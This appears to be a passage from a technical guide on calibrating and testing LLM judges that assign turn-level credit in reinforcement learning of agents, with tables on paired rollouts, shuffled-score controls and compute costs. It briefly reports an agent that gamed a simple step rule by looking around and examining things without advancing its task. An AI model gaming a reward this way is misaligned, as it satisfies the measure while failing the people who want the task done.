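The 95% interval therefore runs from −0.09 to 0.69. With one pair per turn, 200 turns are too few to distinguish this judge from a useless one, so the team needs more runs. The table assumes that the true credit of individual turns varies around the line with a standard deviation of 0.10.

| Pairs per turn, 200 turns | Rollouts | 95% interval for a slope of 0.30 |
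|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | −0.09 to 0.69 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| 8 | 3,200 | 0.15 to 0.45 |
| 4, with shared random numbers | 1,600 | 0.16 to 0.44 |

The last row uses the correlation of 0.57 that Surio and colleagues measured between paired runs. With 1,600 rollouts, running one pair on each of 800 turns gives about the same interval as running four pairs on each of 200 turns. All of this still takes far less compute than measuring the credit of every turn in training.

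Noise in the judge's scores, unlike noise in the outcomes, flattens the slope. The team shouldn't correct for this, because training will use the same noisy scores. If the team plans to average several judge runs in training, it should calibrate the averaged score.

A positive slope can also come entirely from differences between kinds of action, such as searches and purchases. Giving each kind of action its own intercept in the regression removes this effect.

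The slope also suggests a sensible scale for the weight. When half of a group's attempts succeed, GRPO divides outcomes by a standard deviation of 0.5, so a slope of 0.30 becomes 0.60 in units of advantage. A weight of about 0.6 on centred scores, or 0.15 on standardised ones, would shift each turn's advantage by about as much as its predicted credit. These weights are untested, and Fan's team got good results with much larger weights on standardised scores.

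### Compare four kinds of training run

Even well-calibrated scores may not help training, because the outcome rewards may already be enough. The direct test is to train several agents that differ only in their turn scores:

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Real scores against outcome only | Whether adding the judge helps at all |
| Real scores against shuffled scores | Whether it matters which turn gets which score |
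| Shuffled scores against outcome only | The effect of attempt averages, larger updates and added noise |
| Judge A against judge B | How much the trained agent depends on the choice of judge |

The shuffle reorders the scores within each trajectory. In the failed search for the opera house architect, the scores 0.8, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2 might become 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.4. The average stays the same, but the lookup of the wrong man's date of birth now has the highest score. If an agent trained on shuffled scores does as well as one trained on the real ones, the judge's assessment of individual turns did not improve the training.

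*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used this kind of shuffle, though not with a judge's scores. Its method, GACA, combines an advantage for the whole attempt with an advantage from comparing steps taken from the same observed state. GACA gives the step comparison more weight the more surprising the agent's response is relative to the rest of the attempt. On ALFWorld, success was 96.9% with the weights on the right steps and 88.5% with the weights shuffled.

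A constant weight close to GACA's average reached 92.4%, so about half of the 8.3-point gap between GACA and random weights arose because the random weights hurt performance. Shuffled judge scores would add noise in the same way. A judge could beat its own shuffled scores and still be worse than no judge, so the team also needs the outcome-only run. The GACA results are probably inflated because they come from the best checkpoint, chosen on the evaluation tasks.

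*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar control on agents that search Wikipedia. Turn credit came from two automatic checks of what each search retrieved. *Evidence coverage* measures the share of a question's subquestions for which the agent has found the supporting passages. *Answer match* checks whether the retrieved text contains the final answer. The table gives the average F1 score, which measures how closely the agent's answers match the correct ones, across seven sets of questions.

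| Turn credit | Evidence coverage | Answer match |
|---|---|---|
| Given to the search that earned it | 54.3 | 53.5 |
| Shuffled | 52.2 | 50.4 |
| None, outcome only | 51.3 | 51.3 |

With both checks, credit worked better when it went to the search that had earned it. The other differences are less certain, because each average has a standard error of up to 0.9 points from the choice of test questions alone. Huang's team also shuffled credit between attempts at the same question, so a search could receive credit earned in a different attempt. This breaks credit's link to both the attempt and the turn, whereas a shuffle within trajectories breaks only the link to the turn.

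A simple rule is another useful control, because a judge might help only by discouraging pointless actions. Fan and colleagues replaced JEV with a rule that gave 0 to invalid, repeated or ineffective steps and 1 to all others. After 60 iterations on ALFWorld, success in familiar rooms was 72.1% with JEV, 37.1% with plain GRPO and 11.4% with the rule. The agent trained with the rule had learned to look around and examine things, which satisfies the rule but doesn't advance the task. These are single runs, but the large differences show that JEV did more than this rule could.

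### Make the comparison fair

Matching compute means giving the outcome-only run the compute the judge would have used, for example as extra attempts per task. For JEV this hardly matters, because scoring took less than 2% of the training time. A large language model costs far more. On four benchmarks for locating errors, Fan's team paid $10.70 to $27.20 per thousand items with Claude Sonnet 5, compared with $0.06 to $0.73 with JEV. At those prices, one request for each of the 19,200 attempts in an ALFWorld run would cost roughly $205 to $520 with Claude Sonnet 5. It would cost more if the model had to score every step instead of naming the first mistake.

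The team also needs several runs per condition. Final success on ALFWorld varied between Fan's runs with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. With three runs per condition, the 95% interval for a difference extends about 8 points either way. JEV raised success in familiar rooms from 66.3% to 90.0%, which is well outside that range, but a gain of 3 points would fall within it. Four conditions with three runs each would take about 300 to 840 hours on a single GPU, depending on the hardware.

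Stopping early saves money but can give misleading results. JEV led plain GRPO by 35 points after 60 iterations and by 24 after 150. After 10 iterations, validation success was 35.9% with a weight of 1 and 22.7% with a weight of 0.3, but by iteration 60 the smaller weight was ahead.

The final test should use tasks the agent hasn't trained on and, if possible, an outcome measured without a judge. In the standard WebShop setup, 91% of an environment's validation goals also appear among a given group's training goals. JEV's gain was 13.1 points in that setup and 7.8 points on goals the agents had never trained on, though the second figure compares single runs. If only a model can grade the results, the team should follow Song and colleagues and choose a model from a different family than the training judge.

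### Repeat the checks as the agent changes

A judge tested on an agent's first attempts may have to score different kinds of decisions later in training. In one of Fan's ALFWorld runs, looking around and examining things made up 1,359 of 5,819 steps in the first iteration, but only 6 of 5,581 in the seventeenth. JEV scored such steps low both times. This was very useful at first but hardly mattered later, when the judge mainly had to distinguish between more sensible moves.

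The team therefore needs two samples. It should rescore the original trajectories, because a provider may change the model behind its service. It should also draw new turns from the current agent and rerun them with that agent, because the credit of the old turns may have changed. Repeating both checks about every 50 updates is a reasonable start, but the team should repeat them sooner if the judge's average score rises while the agent's success rate does not.

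A warning sign that is easier to check for is a failed attempt that scores higher than a typical success. This almost never happened with JEV in the first 25 iterations of an ALFWorld run, but JEV was given the outcomes, which makes the check easier to pass.

### Turn the results into a choice

| Result of the checks | Choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The slope is clearly positive, and real scores beat both shuffled scores and outcome only | Use the scores | Experiments show gains from added scores; requiring a positive slope is reasoning |
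| The slope is small, or the agent starts to avoid actions that complete the task | Lower the weight | Pilot runs on WebShop; otherwise reasoning |
| The judges agree on the order of turns but not on the size of the differences | Use only the order | Mainly reasoning |
| The judges disagree on a small share of turns | Ignore the scores of those turns | Experiments on whole answers; reasoning for turns |
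| The slope could be zero, or shuffled scores work as well | Keep the judge for debugging | Reasoning, with some support from experiments |

On WebShop, the judge's term dominated the updates at a weight of 1, and the agent was slow to learn to buy. Fan and colleagues therefore lowered the weight to 0.3 there. They chose this value using short pilot runs, which can favour the wrong weight, as the ALFWorld results show.

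A team can use only the order of the scores by replacing them with ranks, as Song and colleagues did with rewards from their patient simulator. For example, they ranked the third turn of each dialogue only against the third turns of other dialogues, so early and late turns were never compared. But ranking gives up the strict guarantee that came with their original, potential-based rewards.

A turn the judges disagree about can get a neutral score. *DRACO* (2026), which grades an agent's steps against a list of criteria, has a similar rule. If no criterion mentions a step, that step receives the average quality of the steps that are mentioned. The team should also check which turns get neutral scores. If the judges mostly disagree about early planning, the scores will no longer help with some of the most important decisions.

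A judge that can't score turns well may still be useful for scoring attempts. *SeekJudge* normally averages its step scores into one reward per attempt. In a variant that also gave each step its own score, the change in test success ranged from −10.0 to +10.3 points across six combinations of agent and application. The average fell by 3.4 points for one agent and barely changed for the other. Developers can also use a judge to find suspicious turns, since a wrong verdict would waste a few minutes of reading but wouldn't be used to train the agent.

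The checks may also contradict each other. If the slope is clearly positive but training doesn't improve, the agent may already be learning the same thing from the outcome rewards, and the team can save money by dropping the judge. If training improves although the slope is close to zero, the scores are probably helping in some other way, for example by discouraging wasted steps. That can be a good reason to keep them, but the team shouldn't describe them as credit signals.

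### State what the claim rests on

Zhang proposes a short form, the CA-ID Card, for stating what a claim about credit means and what evidence supports it. The card has six fields. Here it is filled in for the invented calibration above, with eight pairs per turn:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit and estimand | One turn, compared with a new turn from the same agent; difference in the chance of success |
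| Effective state | Restored copy of the environment and message history |
| Intervention provenance | Actual reruns for 200 turns; judge's predictions for all others |
| Downstream protocol | The agent from update 100 finishes the task within 30 turns; a program checks the answer; the runs use independent random numbers |
| Support and uncertainty | Eight pairs per turn; slope 0.30, interval 0.15 to 0.45; the claim fails if the interval includes zero |
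| Optimisation interface | Centred score, weight 0.5, added to the GRPO advantage; shuffled-score control with the same budget |

The third field is the most informative for LLM judges, because it separates turns that someone has rerun from turns where the score is only a prediction. Zhang recommends comparing a proxy with exact reruns on a shared subset of cases, as the calibration does. The fourth field shows which version of the agent the result covers. The slope applies to the agent from update 100 and may not hold for later versions.

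Zhang calls the card a minimum contract for a claim, not a guarantee that the causal effect can be identified. A team could fill in every field and still restore the state incorrectly. But the card makes such a mistake easier to find, and it prevents a team from saying "the judge measures credit" in place of "the agent improved when we added the judge".

### Signals that need no judge

Before paying for a judge, a team should check whether its task offers something more direct.

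**Verifiable turn checks** need a program that can detect progress. To measure evidence coverage, Huang and colleagues built 14,000 questions from linked facts and recorded the subquestions and supporting passages for each. A search earns credit only for evidence that the agent hadn't already found. Answer match needs only the final answer, which it looks for in the search results. It achieved almost three quarters of the gain from coverage, but it is more likely to give credit wrongly because a page can contain the answer by chance.

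Such checks mainly improve what they measure. On 1,200 separate questions, the agent trained on coverage found all the required evidence for 167, compared with 142 for the agent trained on outcomes alone. But with the same amount of evidence, it didn't consistently answer better than the other agent.

**Implicit step rewards** replace the judge with a second model that learns from outcomes. In iStar, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, start this model as a copy of the agent by default and train it alongside the agent. It learns from pairs of attempts, one better and one worse, by making the turns of the better attempt more probable. The reward for a turn is

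r = β · log(probability under the second model / probability under the agent)

β is a scaling constant, and "the agent" means the version that made the attempt. If attempts that open the page about Utzon usually succeed, the second model gives that click a higher probability, and the click earns a positive reward. iStar standardises these rewards within the group and adds them to the outcome advantage, as Fan's team did with JEV's scores.

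iStar needs no step labels or additional rollouts, but it needs attempts with different outcomes and enough memory to train a second model. Its training compares only whole attempts, so a habit that often accompanies success can earn credit without causing it. It doesn't always avoid judges either. In SOTOPIA, a set of simulated social conversations, no program can verify success, so a model has to score the outcome. Liu, Wang and colleagues report that iStar raised goal completion there by up to 48% in conversations with GPT-4o, which also graded the results.

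**Progress advantage**, from *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, scores a turn by how much more probable reinforcement learning made it. The team needs token probabilities from the model before and after that training, which rules out most commercial models. If the two versions differ too much, general differences in style dominate the score, and if they differ too little, the score can't separate good actions from bad ones.

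The paper tested progress advantage on finished attempts. Using it to choose the best of eight led to success more often than using the agent's confidence or trained reward models. This supports using it to select attempts, for example for human review. The paper didn't test it as a training reward, and that use calls for caution. If the later version is the agent in training, the reward favours whatever training has already made more likely, including bad habits. A fixed pair of models avoids this loop, but its scores reflect what a fully trained model would achieve from that point, not what the current agent would.

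| Signal | What the team needs | Tested in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence coverage | Subquestions and supporting passages for every task | Yes |
| Answer match | The correct answer and readable search results | Yes |
| iStar | Attempts with different outcomes, a second model to train | Yes |
| Progress advantage | Token probabilities from before and after reinforcement learning | No |
| Prompted judge | A readable log and a well-chosen question | Yes, with mixed results |

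### When tasks cannot be replayed or verified

Some agents, such as one that negotiates with suppliers by email, do work that offers none of these alternatives. The team can't send a real supplier two versions of the same message and compare the replies. No program can check whether a message was tactful, and it may take months to learn whether the deal was good. A judge can still read the messages and flag that the agent revealed its highest price in the first one. Without a judge, the team often has no practical way to get a turn-level signal for such tasks.

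Judges are also useful for tasks with no single correct answer, such as writing research reports. *Dr.Credit* (2026) trains agents to write these reports and bases the credit for each turn on a list of criteria for the report. The method keeps a record of the evidence the agent has already found for each criterion. Without this record, scores fell by an average of 3.0 points on three benchmarks. Any judge of research turns should probably receive similar information, so that it doesn't reward the same discovery twice.

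The tasks that most need a judge are also the hardest to calibrate it on. A team can simulate these tasks, for example by having a language model play a supplier, and run the paired rollouts in the simulation. A positive slope there is only indirect evidence about real suppliers, so it is sensible to give the scores less weight at first. The team can also ask the judge narrower questions, such as "Did the agent reveal its limit before receiving an offer?" instead of "Did this message help?" Narrower questions leave less room for interpretation, and people can check a sample of the answers.

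Once real outcomes are known, the team can test whether the negotiations the judge scored highly led to better deals. This can show that the judge gives high scores to the wrong kind of negotiation, but not which message was responsible for the outcome.
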